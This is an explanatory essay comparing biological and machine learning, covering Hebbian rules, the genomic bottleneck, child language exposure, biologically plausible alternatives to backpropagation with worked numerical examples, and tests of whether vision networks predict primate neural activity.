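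On its own, Hebb's rule makes weights grow without limit, because a stronger synapse produces more output, which strengthens it further. Erkki Oja's 1982 version adds a term that holds them back:

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,y\,(x_i-y\,w_i)$$

Suppose a neuron has three inputs that vary equally around zero. The first two tend to rise and fall together, while the third varies independently. Under Oja's rule, the weights settle at about 0.71, 0.71 and 0 (or -0.71, -0.71 and 0). These weights capture the strongest pattern in the input, although the neuron received no information about what the pattern is for. Montanari and colleagues use the same rule to store memories in a Hopfield network.

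A Hebbian rule, which strengthens whatever has just happened, cannot improve a tennis stroke, because it reinforces bad strokes as much as good ones. Brains seem to overcome this by combining Hebbian changes with other signals. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that in the mouse striatum, pairing an input with the receiving cell's firing enlarged the synapse's spine only if dopamine arrived within about two seconds.

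### What the genome supplies

Some animal behaviour is innate. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while their close relatives, deer mice, dig short burrows without one. Each species digs its own type of burrow even when raised by the other. In a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from innate brain wiring, and that the genome could not specify each connection individually.

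He compares the information in the genome with the information needed to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron has 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of each one takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome holds. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and around 7,000 synapses. A list of its connections would take fewer than 60,000 bits, far less than the roughly 200 million bits in its genome.

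A mammal's genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as a rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it may be useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome have to capture general regularities. He and his colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by training a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. Even with the weights compressed by several orders of magnitude, the larger network was almost as accurate before any training of its own as a fully trained one.

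The calculation puts an upper limit on how much detail the genome can specify, but it does not show how much of human ability is innate. Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, which is plenty of space to encode reflexes, learning rules and a map of which areas connect to which.

The genome also has to determine what counts as a reward. Temporal-difference learning takes the reward $r(t)$ as given, and Mesa reports that it is still unclear how the brain assigns a value to a reward.

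### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and takes up about 96% of the human brain's volume. He thinks it learns "from scratch", meaning that the genome supplies its layout and learning rules but no useful content, so its early outputs are no better than random. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for hunger, pain, fear and some social instincts, and sends teaching signals to the Learning Subsystem.

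The theory has to explain how an innate circuit can respond to something learned. The genome cannot connect fear to the neurons that represent the word "spider", because their position depends on what a person learns. Byrnes proposes that part of the Learning Subsystem learns to predict the Steering Subsystem's reactions. A crude detector in the brainstem reacts to something small scuttling nearby, and other circuits learn which thoughts and sights come before that reaction. Eventually the word "spider" alone can trigger the reaction.

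Many developmental psychologists would reject learning from scratch. Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have innate "core knowledge" of objects, people and number. Experiments on monkeys give each side some support. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. But Arcaro and Livingstone also found that a newborn monkey's visual cortex already contains ordered maps of the visual field. Byrnes can accept the maps as layout, but it is hard to separate layout from content.

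The theory is also difficult to test, because Byrnes can attribute almost any newborn ability to the Steering Subsystem, as he does with newborns' preference for face-like patterns. Evidence that a newborn's behaviour depends on specific knowledge in the cortex would count against the theory, but such experiments are hard to do. Some critics object that the division resembles the discredited idea of a rational brain built on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes replies that his division concerns what the parts do and makes no claim about which evolved first.

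### How much data a child gets

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, and a child who heard 7 million words a year would need almost 4 million years to hear them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the child's advantage, since Qwen3 learned more than 100 languages and a lot of mathematics and programming.

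The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, and the organisers test them on grammar and language understanding. In the first year, the winning models scored higher on these tests than models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to present easy material first, as parents might, mostly failed. In 2024, the best entry learned by both predicting the next word and filling in gaps. No entry that year that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own models.

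The amount of text is therefore not the main obstacle to learning grammar. But the 2024 organisers found that entries using more computation tended to score higher. Many models had also trained on the same text dozens of times or more, which no child does. For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. The tests also cover only part of what a 13-year-old can do with language, and small models remain far behind large ones in knowledge and reasoning.

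Children also see, touch and act. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, they have delivered about 10¹⁴ bytes by that age. Qwen3's training text is similar in size, at 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes if each token takes four bytes. But most of the visual data are repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak at close to the usual age, so vision cannot explain how children learn language from so few words.

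A network can learn some word meanings from one child's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on a child's head. Given a common word, it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did this without innate knowledge of objects or people, but it learned only a small vocabulary.

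### Does evolution count as training?

Children may learn efficiently because evolution has already shaped their brains before birth. Zador suggests that much of what engineers call training corresponds to evolution rather than to an animal's own learning. On this view, we should compare a language model's training with evolution and childhood together.

The genome is too small for evolution to have stored anything like a training set in it. Its 750 megabytes could hold only about 1/190,000 of Qwen3's training text, even if none of it were needed for the rest of the body. Children cannot inherit vocabulary either, since a child born to Japanese parents who grows up in Finland learns Finnish as easily as any other child. Natural selection also provides a far less informative signal than a language model's loss. It depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, and those offspring do not inherit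 the synaptic changes that occurred during the animal's life.

Evolution could supply a good starting layout, suitable learning rules and useful rewards. AI researchers choose these for a model, and they also rely on decades of trial and error that nobody counts as part of its training data. A comparison that counts evolution as part of the brain's training should include those decades of failed designs too.

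Estimates of the computation involved depend enormously on whether they cover one lifetime or all of evolution. In a 2020 report on when AI might match people, Ajeya Cotra estimated that one human childhood and early adulthood involves about 10²⁴ operations, and that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. The smaller number applies if someone already has a design as good as the brain's, and the larger one if they have to find such a design by blind search. Engineers are in neither position, because they can use gradient descent and copy ideas from existing brains.

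## How could an error signal reach the connections that caused it?

A teaching signal usually reflects the combined activity of many neurons. When a player hits a tennis ball into the net, thousands of synapses have contributed to the stroke, and most of them are several cells away from the muscles. Some should get stronger, some should get weaker, and many should stay as they are. The problem of working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, is called credit assignment.

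The simplest method sends every neuron the same signal, which is roughly how dopamine works. Each neuron's activity varies a little at random, and its synapses change to favour the variations that were followed by better results. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, explain that such learning slows down greatly as a network grows, because the other neurons' variations obscure the effect of any one. If 10,000 neurons vary independently and affect the result equally, the correlation between one neuron's activity and the result is 0.01, and detecting it takes on the order of 10,000 attempts. Backpropagation avoids this problem by calculating a separate signal for every neuron.

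### Backpropagation in a small network

Consider a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and an output unit that sums its weighted inputs. The weights from the input to the hidden units are 0.5 and 1, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are 0.8 and −0.4. The input and the correct output are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

1. The hidden units put out 0.5 and 1, so the output is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0. The error, meaning the right output minus the actual one, is 1.
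2. Each output weight changes by the step size times the error times the activity of its hidden unit. With a step size of 0.1, the weights rise by 0.05 and 0.1, to 0.85 and −0.3.
3. The error passes backwards through the original output weights, which gives the hidden units signals of 0.8 and −0.4. The first unit should become more active and the second less active, because the second one lowers the output.
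4. Each hidden weight changes by the step size times its unit's signal times the input. The weights become 0.58 and 0.96.
5. For the same input, the output is now 0.85 × 0.58 − 0.3 × 0.96, or about 0.21, and the error has fallen to 0.79.

If both hidden units had received the error itself, the second one's weight would have risen and pushed the output the wrong way. In a network with more layers, the signal $\delta_j$ for unit $j$ comes from the signals of the units it feeds:

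$$\delta_j=\sigma'(z_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the forward weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$, and $\sigma'(z_j)$ is the slope of unit $j$'s activation function at its current total. In the example both slopes are 1. Repeating the formula layer by layer gives every unit its signal in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes.

### Why neuroscientists doubted it

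Objections to backpropagation as an account of the brain appeared soon after it became popular in 1986. According to Lillicrap and colleagues, Francis Crick noted in 1989 that a literal version would need information to travel rapidly back along each axon from its synapses. Axons carry chemicals backwards, but far too slowly for this, so a brain would need a second set of connections to carry the errors.

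Those connections would need to have the same strengths as the forward ones. In step 3 the backward weights are 0.8 and −0.4 because those are the forward weights, and they would have to change whenever the forward weights did. Stephen Grossberg called this the weight transport problem. Areas of the cortex often connect in both directions, but neuroscientists do not think the strengths match so exactly.

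The example makes several other demands:

- The signal for the second hidden unit is negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, or separate cells could carry positive and negative errors.
- The backward signals must not disturb the forward ones. If the −0.4 reached the second hidden unit as ordinary inhibition, the unit's activity would fall from 1 to 0.6, and the output would change while the error was still on its way. Feedback in the brain generally does affect firing.
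- Step 4 uses the input from the forward pass, so the network has to store it until the error arrives. By then a real neuron may be responding to something else. Recurrent networks have to store their activity at every moment, because training treats each moment as another layer.
- The formula needs the slope of the activation function, and a spike has no useful slope.

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) consider the mirrored weights and the separate error pathway more serious problems than the need for negative signals. All these objections concern the textbook procedure. A brain might still produce similar signals in other ways, and researchers have proposed several.

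### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward weights do not have to mirror the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, the error passes back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually come to match them. This is easiest to see if the hidden units in the example are linear, their incoming weights start at zero, and the two layers take turns learning with a step size of 1. Suppose both feedback weights are 0.5.

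1. The output is 0 and the error is 1. Both hidden units receive a signal of 0.5, although backpropagation would have sent 0.8 and −0.4. Both hidden weights rise to 0.5.
2. The hidden activities are now 0.5 and 0.5, the same pattern as the feedback weights. The output is 0.2 and the error 0.8.
3. The output weights change in proportion to the hidden activities, so both rise by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, to 1.2 and 0.
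4. Another round raises the hidden weights to 0.7 and the output weights to about 1.31 and 0.11. Both output weights are now positive, like the feedback weights.

The feedback for the second unit had the wrong sign at first, and it became right because the forward weight changed. If we treat each pair of weights as a direction, the angle between the forward and feedback weights fell from 72 to 40 degrees. Learning works as long as the random signal stays within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send, though learning is slow near that limit. In Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments, the angle started near 90 degrees and shrank but never reached zero. On handwritten digits, networks trained this way had an average error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

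Feedback alignment still needs signed errors and a pathway that changes synapses without changing activity. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* also reports that feedback alignment does worse as networks get deeper.

Feedback connections can also learn to mirror the forward ones. Under backpropagation, a forward weight changes by the activity at one end times the error signal at the other. David Zipser and David Rumelhart suggested changing a feedback connection between the same two places by the same amount, but the two weights then match only if they start out equal. Kolen–Pollack learning also shrinks both weights slightly at every step, so they need not start out equal. If they start at 0.8 and 0.5 and lose 10% each time, the difference between them falls from 0.3 to less than 0.04 in 20 steps, whatever other changes they share.

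### Target propagation

Target propagation sends back the activity each layer should have had, instead of an error. A second set of connections learns to reverse each layer by reconstructing the layer's input from its output. These connections do not need to copy the forward weights.

Suppose the reverse connections in the original example turn an output $y$ into estimated hidden activities of $y$ and −0.5$y$. This is a valid inverse because the forward weights turn those activities back into 0.8$y$ + 0.2$y$ = $y$.

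1. The actual output, 0, gives estimates of 0 and 0. The right output, 1, gives 1 and −0.5.
2. The differences between the two sets of estimates are 1 and −0.5. Adding them to the actual hidden activities, 0.5 and 1, gives targets of 1.5 and 0.5.
3. If the hidden units reached these targets, the output would be 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, which is right.
4. Each hidden unit changes its incoming weights to bring its activity closer to its own target.

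Using differences corrects for an imperfect inverse. One output doesn't contain enough information to recover two hidden activities, and the reverse connections estimated the activities as 0 and 0 when the true values were 0.5 and 1.

Target propagation has trouble with class labels. In its plain version, every picture of a cat produces the same target for a given layer, even though the pictures look different and early layers should respond to them differently. Difference target propagation, as first tested, used an ordinary gradient to set the targets of the last hidden layer, so it still relied on backpropagation there. When Bartunov and colleagues removed that gradient, the networks did worse.

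### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, neurons in one area predict the activity of neurons in another, and separate error neurons signal the difference. The responses of the mouse visual cortex to a frozen picture look like signals of this kind. The error neurons can also solve credit assignment if the network has time to settle before it learns. In the same small network:

1. The input stays fixed at 1 and the output at the right answer, also 1. The input predicts hidden activities of 0.5 and 1, which in turn predict an output of 0. The output's error neuron therefore starts at 1.
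2. The hidden activities shift to reduce the total of the squared errors. The first rises and the second falls. This lowers the output error but creates errors in the hidden layer, whose activities no longer match what the input predicts.
3. The network settles when each hidden error equals its forward weight times the remaining output error, $\varepsilon$. The shifts have then raised the predicted output by 0.8 × 0.8$\varepsilon$ + 0.4 × 0.4$\varepsilon$ = 0.8$\varepsilon$. So $\varepsilon$ = 1 − 0.8$\varepsilon$, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.56 and the hidden errors 0.44 and −0.22.
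4. Each weight changes by the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end.

The hidden errors have the same signs and ratio as backpropagation's 0.8 and −0.4, but they are smaller because settling has already removed part of the output error. They match exactly if the network keeps using its original predictions while it settles, but Al Mubasher and Awad note that this assumption makes the scheme less biologically plausible.

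Step 3 again uses the forward weights to carry errors back. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) lists this copying of weights among the problems of the classic predictive coding model. Settling also takes time, which an animal may not have when it needs to react quickly.

In equilibrium propagation, the network settles twice, first freely and then with the output nudged slightly towards the right answer. Each synapse changes according to the difference between the two states. As the nudge gets smaller, these changes approach the true gradient, but only in networks whose activity settles by minimising a single quantity.

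### Errors in the upper dendrites

The shape of pyramidal neurons suggests a way to learn without separate phases. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives mostly on the upper branches of the apical dendrites, which extend far towards the surface of the cortex. A neuron could therefore receive the two kinds of signal in different places, instead of at different times as in backpropagation.

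In a model by João Sacramento and colleagues, the error appears in the upper dendrites as whatever is left after inhibition:

1. A higher area sends its activity down to the apical dendrites of a lower one.
2. Inhibitory cells in the lower area learn to predict this feedback and cancel it. If the feedback raises the voltage by 3 millivolts, they lower it by 3.
3. When the right answer pushes the higher area's activity up, the feedback rises to, say, 3.4 millivolts, but the inhibition stays the same.
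4. The remaining 0.4 millivolts is the error signal, and the synapses near the cell body strengthen accordingly.

Max and colleagues object that the inhibitory cells would need to copy the activity of particular pyramidal cells exactly. This is unlikely, because real inhibitory cells combine inputs from many neurons. In their simulations, models that compute errors in dendrites also failed to scale beyond two areas.

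In Max and colleagues' own model, pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the cortex carry errors, and those in layer 5 carry the network's representation of its input. Each group passes signals from area to area through its own connections. Activity and learning run continuously, without separate phases. The researchers report that the model learns across many areas about as well as ordinary artificial networks do.

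Researchers largely disagree on how a brain would stop feedback from interfering with sensory signals. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists five proposals: keeping feedback weak, filtering it differently in time, processing it in separate cells, processing it in separate parts of the same cell, or cancelling what is predictable. Other researchers focus on bursts of spikes. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues propose in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* that feedback to the dendrites controls the bursts, and the bursts control how synapses change.

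### How well the alternatives scale

A rule that explains learning in the brain should be able to learn hard tasks, but for years researchers tested the alternatives to backpropagation only on easy ones. Bartunov and colleagues were the first to try several of these alternatives on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They avoided convolutional networks, in which many units share weights, because separate neurons have no known way to keep their synapses equal. Avoiding these networks made the task harder for every method.

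| Method (2018) | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 6.9% |
| Target propagation, best version | 1.7% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

Feedback alignment and some versions of target propagation had come close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, but their success on these easy tasks was a poor guide to their performance on harder ones. Bartunov and colleagues cautioned that better tuning might help these methods, and that researchers had spent years working out which network designs suit backpropagation.

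Some later methods have nearly closed the gap. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey, completed in August 2026, collects the best results for each method. The comparisons in the table use ordinary convolutional networks.

| Method | Test | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, 50 layers | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Kolen–Pollack learning | ImageNet, 50 layers | 76.1% | 77.1% |
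| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, 18 layers | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Forward-Forward | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Equilibrium propagation | Small photographs, ten categories | 88.3% | About 0.6 points higher |

The first three methods learn feedback that does the same job as a mirrored copy of the forward weights, so the weight transport problem no longer looks like a serious obstacle. But they still send signed errors back through the network, layer by layer. Forward-Forward avoids this by training each layer separately to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, but it is far less accurate. Predictive coding has matched backpropagation on small networks, but in one comparison it needed about 100 times as much computation.

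Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that no alternative matches backpropagation's combination of scalability, generality and fit with existing hardware. No one has used an alternative to train a language model on the scale of the GPT series. Al Mubasher and Awad would revise their view if a strictly local rule, one that sends no error signal back through the network, matched backpropagation on such a model or on ImageNet with a similar amount of computation.

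Adding more biological constraints can make learning harder. In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units and no mirrored weights. Each hidden unit received the error for only one of the ten possible answers. These networks were 96.7% accurate on handwritten digits and 61.7% on small colour photographs, compared with 97.6% and 69.1% for networks that used random feedback and had no restriction on the signs of their weights. The constraints therefore lowered accuracy more on the harder task. On one simulated running task, though, the constrained networks did better than networks trained by backpropagation.

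Error signals can also arrive late. A method called e-prop handles this by giving each synapse a fading trace of recent activity in the two neurons it connects. When an error signal arrives, the synapse changes in proportion to what is left of its trace. If the trace loses 10% per step, an event ten steps earlier still counts for about 35% of its original value. The network therefore does not have to store its history. Al Mubasher and Awad report that e-prop has learned to recognise speech sounds and play simple video games, but not quite as well as backpropagation through time, which does store the history.

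### Opposite signals in neighbouring neurons

To look for neuron-specific teaching signals in an animal, an experimenter has to know which way each neuron's activity should change. In ordinary behaviour this is unknown, because a neuron's effect on the outcome passes through too many other cells. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing for themselves how the neurons would affect the outcome. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures here come from the January 2025 preprint.

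In each of six mice, the team chose eight or ten layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. They split these neurons at random into a "plus" group and a "minus" group of equal size, which lay intermingled in the tissue. A computer subtracted the average activity of the minus group from that of the plus group and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. If the pattern reached the horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse received a drop of sugar water.

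The arrangement resembles the hidden layer of the worked example, with a positive output weight for one group and a negative one for the other. A broadcast signal would affect both groups the same way, whereas backpropagation would send them signals of opposite sign. Over two weeks the mice improved at the task. On average, the plus neurons stayed about as active as before and the minus neurons became less active.

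To find signals specific to the dendrites, the team used a fluorescent calcium indicator to record each neuron's activity at two points on its main upper dendrite, one near the cell body and one just below the uppermost branches. Activity usually appeared at both points together, but the relative size of the two signals varied. For each neuron, the team drew the line that best predicted the upper signal from the lower one and measured how far each event lay above or below it. An event above the line meant the dendrite was more active than expected from the cell body's activity.

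These deviations carried information about the task and the surrounding network:

| What the team decoded | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether an event lay above or below the line, from the activity of surrounding neurons | 61%, in the roughly 20% of neurons where the prediction worked |
| Whether a trial would succeed, from the deviations in the two seconds before its outcome | 57% |
| Whether a trial had succeeded, from the deviations in the two seconds after | 63% |

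All three accuracies are above chance, but they are low enough that the signals must be either weak or hard to measure.

Most importantly, the signals had opposite signs in the plus and minus neurons. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the upper dendrites of the plus neurons were relatively more active and those of the minus neurons relatively less. When it was turning away, the reverse was true. This held in all six mice, and also when the team considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations.

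In a second set of mice, the team used light to switch on inhibitory cells that act on the upper dendrites. This eliminated the opposite signals and disrupted learning. Mark Harnett, who led the research, called the study the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

In the blocking experiment, switching on the inhibitory cells also made the layer 5 neurons active less often. The team recalibrated the display to keep the target within reach, but quieter neurons might still learn less for reasons unrelated to error signals. The experiment shows that learning required something that the inhibition removed, and the opposite signals are one candidate.

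### How close is this to backpropagation?

The signals in the mice depended on how each group of neurons affected the outcome. Backpropagation requires this dependence, and a uniform broadcast cannot produce it. The signals differed from backpropagation in other ways.

The dendritic signals followed changes in the error rather than the error itself. Suppose the pattern is 60 degrees from the target and not moving. The error is large, so backpropagation would send strong signals, but the dendritic signals would be near zero. If the pattern then turned to 30 degrees from the target, the dendritic signals would appear because the error was shrinking. Francioni and colleagues think their results might also fit the difference version of target propagation.

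The same pattern appeared in neurons that had no direct effect on the display but whose activity was correlated with that of the plus or minus group. Backpropagation sends no signal to a unit that has no influence on the output. These neurons may have influenced the display indirectly through their connections to the chosen ones, but the signals may also go to sets of neurons that tend to fire together, in which case they are not strictly neuron-specific.

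It is also uncertain whether the signals drive learning. Input to the upper dendrites can help a neuron fire, and when plus neurons fire more, the pattern turns towards the target. The dendritic activity could therefore help the mouse control the display from moment to moment, which would make it a cause of the improvement rather than a response to it. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish this from a signal that changes synapses. They found that the signals predicted which neurons would change their activity over the following days, which is consistent with a role in learning but does not prove it.

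The source of the signals is also unknown. They might come from higher areas of the cortex, neuromodulators such as dopamine, or local circuits. The brain cannot have obtained them by copying the forward weights, because the rule that linked the neurons to the display existed only in the computer. The mouse must have learned from experience which neurons helped.

This experiment did not test whether the brain can carry errors back through many layers, which is backpropagation's main achievement. The chosen neurons drove the display directly, and the team recorded from only one area. A stronger test would be to record from two connected areas during learning and check whether the signals in the earlier area depend on the errors in the later area and on the connections between the two.

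The brain almost certainly does not run textbook backpropagation, which uses exact copies of weights and a separate backward pass. It may still calculate something close to a gradient, and the success of learned feedback on ImageNet shows that an approximation can be good enough. If it does, we would have some reason to expect that gradient descent can find what brains learn, given similar teaching signals and a similar starting point. If the brain learns quite differently, artificial networks could still arrive at the same functions, but we would have no reason from how brains learn to expect it.

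## Do networks that predict brain activity compute as the brain does?

A network that gives the same outputs as a brain may reach them by different steps. To compare the steps, neuroscientists show the same pictures to an animal and a network and test whether the activity of the network's units predicts the activity of the animal's neurons. Image-recognition networks predict neural activity much better than earlier models of vision, and many researchers now treat them as the leading theories of the visual cortex. But networks with very different designs predict it about equally well, so a good prediction is weak evidence that a network works as the cortex does.

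### The standard test

Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, review a decade of these comparisons in monkeys. A typical test has four steps:

1. Show a monkey hundreds or thousands of pictures, several times each, and record the average response of each neuron to each picture.
2. Run the same pictures through a trained network and record the output of every unit in one layer.
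3. For each neuron, use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of the units' outputs that best matches the neuron's responses.
4. Use this weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

If $a_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for picture $x$, the predicted response is

$$\hat r(x)=b+\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x)$$

Step 3 fits $b$ and the weights $w_i$, which define a linear map from the network to the neuron. The network's own weights do not change.

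The score is the share of the variation in a neuron's responses that the predictions explain, corrected for noise. The correction is needed because a neuron's responses to the same picture vary randomly, and no model can predict the random part. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, measure a neuron's reliability by splitting the repetitions into two halves and correlating the responses. The correction divides the correlation between predictions and responses by the square root of the neuron's reliability alone, because the network's outputs contain no noise. If the reliability is 0.81 and the correlation is 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.67, and squaring it gives a score of 44%.

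The method became important in 2013 and 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues, among others, applied it to the first networks that could recognise objects about as well as monkeys. Those networks had learned only to name the objects in photographs, and nobody had adjusted them to match a brain. Yet they predicted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, and in an earlier visual area called V4, much better than previous models. Kar and DiCarlo put the usual score at about 50% of the explainable variation. Some of the networks also confuse the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys do. (As noted earlier, feedforward networks do worse on the later part of the neurons' responses.)

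### Why very different networks score alike

The linear map is very flexible. For pictures of the usual size, the layer that Kostousov and colleagues used has about 100,000 units, so the map for each neuron has about as many weights. They fitted these weights to 2,560 pictures at a time. With more weights than pictures, a map can usually match any list of responses exactly, including random ones. Researchers therefore favour maps with small weights and test them on new pictures, so that a map can't score well by memorising the training responses.

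A map can still build a neuron's response out of ingredients that the brain does not use. Suppose a neuron's response is $2e+r$, where $e$ measures how many edges a picture contains and $r$ how round its shapes are. One network has a unit for $e$ and a unit for $r$. Another has units for $e+r$ and $e-r$. The second network also predicts the neuron perfectly, because

$$1.5\,(e+r)+0.5\,(e-r)=2e+r$$

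The test cannot distinguish the two networks, although no unit in the second one measures only edges or only roundness. A more flexible map can hide even larger differences. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* replaced the linear map with a small neural network and got considerably better predictions from the same eight image-recognition networks, so any score depends on the map as well as the network.

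In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021), Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 to 138 million adjustable numbers. They used brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. They tested whether pairs of pictures that produced similar activity in the brain also produced similar activity in the network, rather than predicting single neurons. Training the networks to recognise objects let them explain 57% more of the explainable variation. Adjusting how much each of a network's features counted, to fit the brain data, improved the match by a further 124%, so more than half of the final match came from this fitting. After both steps, all nine networks matched the brain equally well.

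Storrs and colleagues think the nine networks' shared design, many layers of filters that each respond to a small part of the picture, matters more than their differences. If they are right, the similar scores reveal something about the cortex, but only in outline. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* also found nearly equal scores for convolutional networks and transformers, even though their internal activity clearly differed. It suggests a less favourable explanation, that the methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. The choice of training pictures affected the scores more than the network's design did.

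Even networks that have never processed a picture can predict the brain's response to pictures well. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested how well language models, working from captions, predicted the brain activity of four people and six macaque monkeys looking at the same 1,000 photographs. The models predicted the monkeys' activity in much the same way as the people's. Monkeys have no language, so the earlier finding that language models predict activity in the human visual cortex is weak evidence for the suggestion, made by some researchers, that language shapes human vision. The models probably succeed because captions and neurons both carry information about what is in the picture. If a neuron responds to faces and the caption mentions a woman smiling, a language model can predict the response without doing anything that resembles seeing.

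### New kinds of picture

A map that relies on correlations between image features should fail on images that lack those correlations. In ordinary photographs, for example, a blue area near the top is usually sky, so a unit that detects blue can stand in for one that detects outdoor scenes. An abstract blue pattern would activate only the unit that detects blue.

Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested this in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, using recordings from area V4 in three macaques. They fitted the maps on pictures of ordinary objects against natural backgrounds, then used them to predict responses to computer-generated abstract patterns. The table gives the results for one widely used network, ResNet-50.

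| Correlation between predicted and actual responses | Neurons, ordinary objects | Neurons, abstract patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Below 0.4 | None | 40% |

When Ren and Bashivan fitted the map to the abstract patterns instead, it predicted responses to those patterns better but almost completely failed on the ordinary objects. A single set of weights may suit both kinds of picture, but fitting to either kind alone does not find it. Accuracy dropped on the kind of picture not used for fitting across the range of networks they tested. Networks trained on pictures altered to mislead them often predicted neurons' responses to that kind of picture better, but networks that were better at recognising objects in drawings and other unusual pictures did not.

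Researchers can also use a network to design pictures that should make a neuron respond in a chosen way. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo created patterns to make particular V4 neurons fire as fast as possible. According to *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, the neurons fired 39% faster than for any natural picture. This is a harder test than ordinary prediction, because the network has to predict responses to pictures unlike any used in the fitting. Networks that better predicted responses to natural pictures also gave better control.

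Among today's best networks, how well a network predicts neurons' responses to ordinary pictures is no longer a good guide to how well it can be used to control those neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment on networks that had seemed to predict monkeys' neurons equally well. The researchers used each network to make series of pictures that should take a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range. Showing these pictures to monkeys revealed differences between the networks. A review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, summarised in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), recommends choosing pictures for which rival models predict different responses, because even thousands of photographs can't show which model is right if all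 the models make the same predictions about them.

### Predicting the network from the brain

The standard test uses a linear map to predict neurons from the network's units, so it does not penalize a network for units that are irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose a network has three units that measure independent features $a$, $b$ and $c$, and every recorded neuron responds to some linear mixture of $a$ and $b$. The map can predict every neuron perfectly by giving $c$ a weight of zero, and the score would still be 100% if the network had a hundred more units with no counterpart in the brain. A linear map from the neurons to the network could recover only $a$ and $b$.

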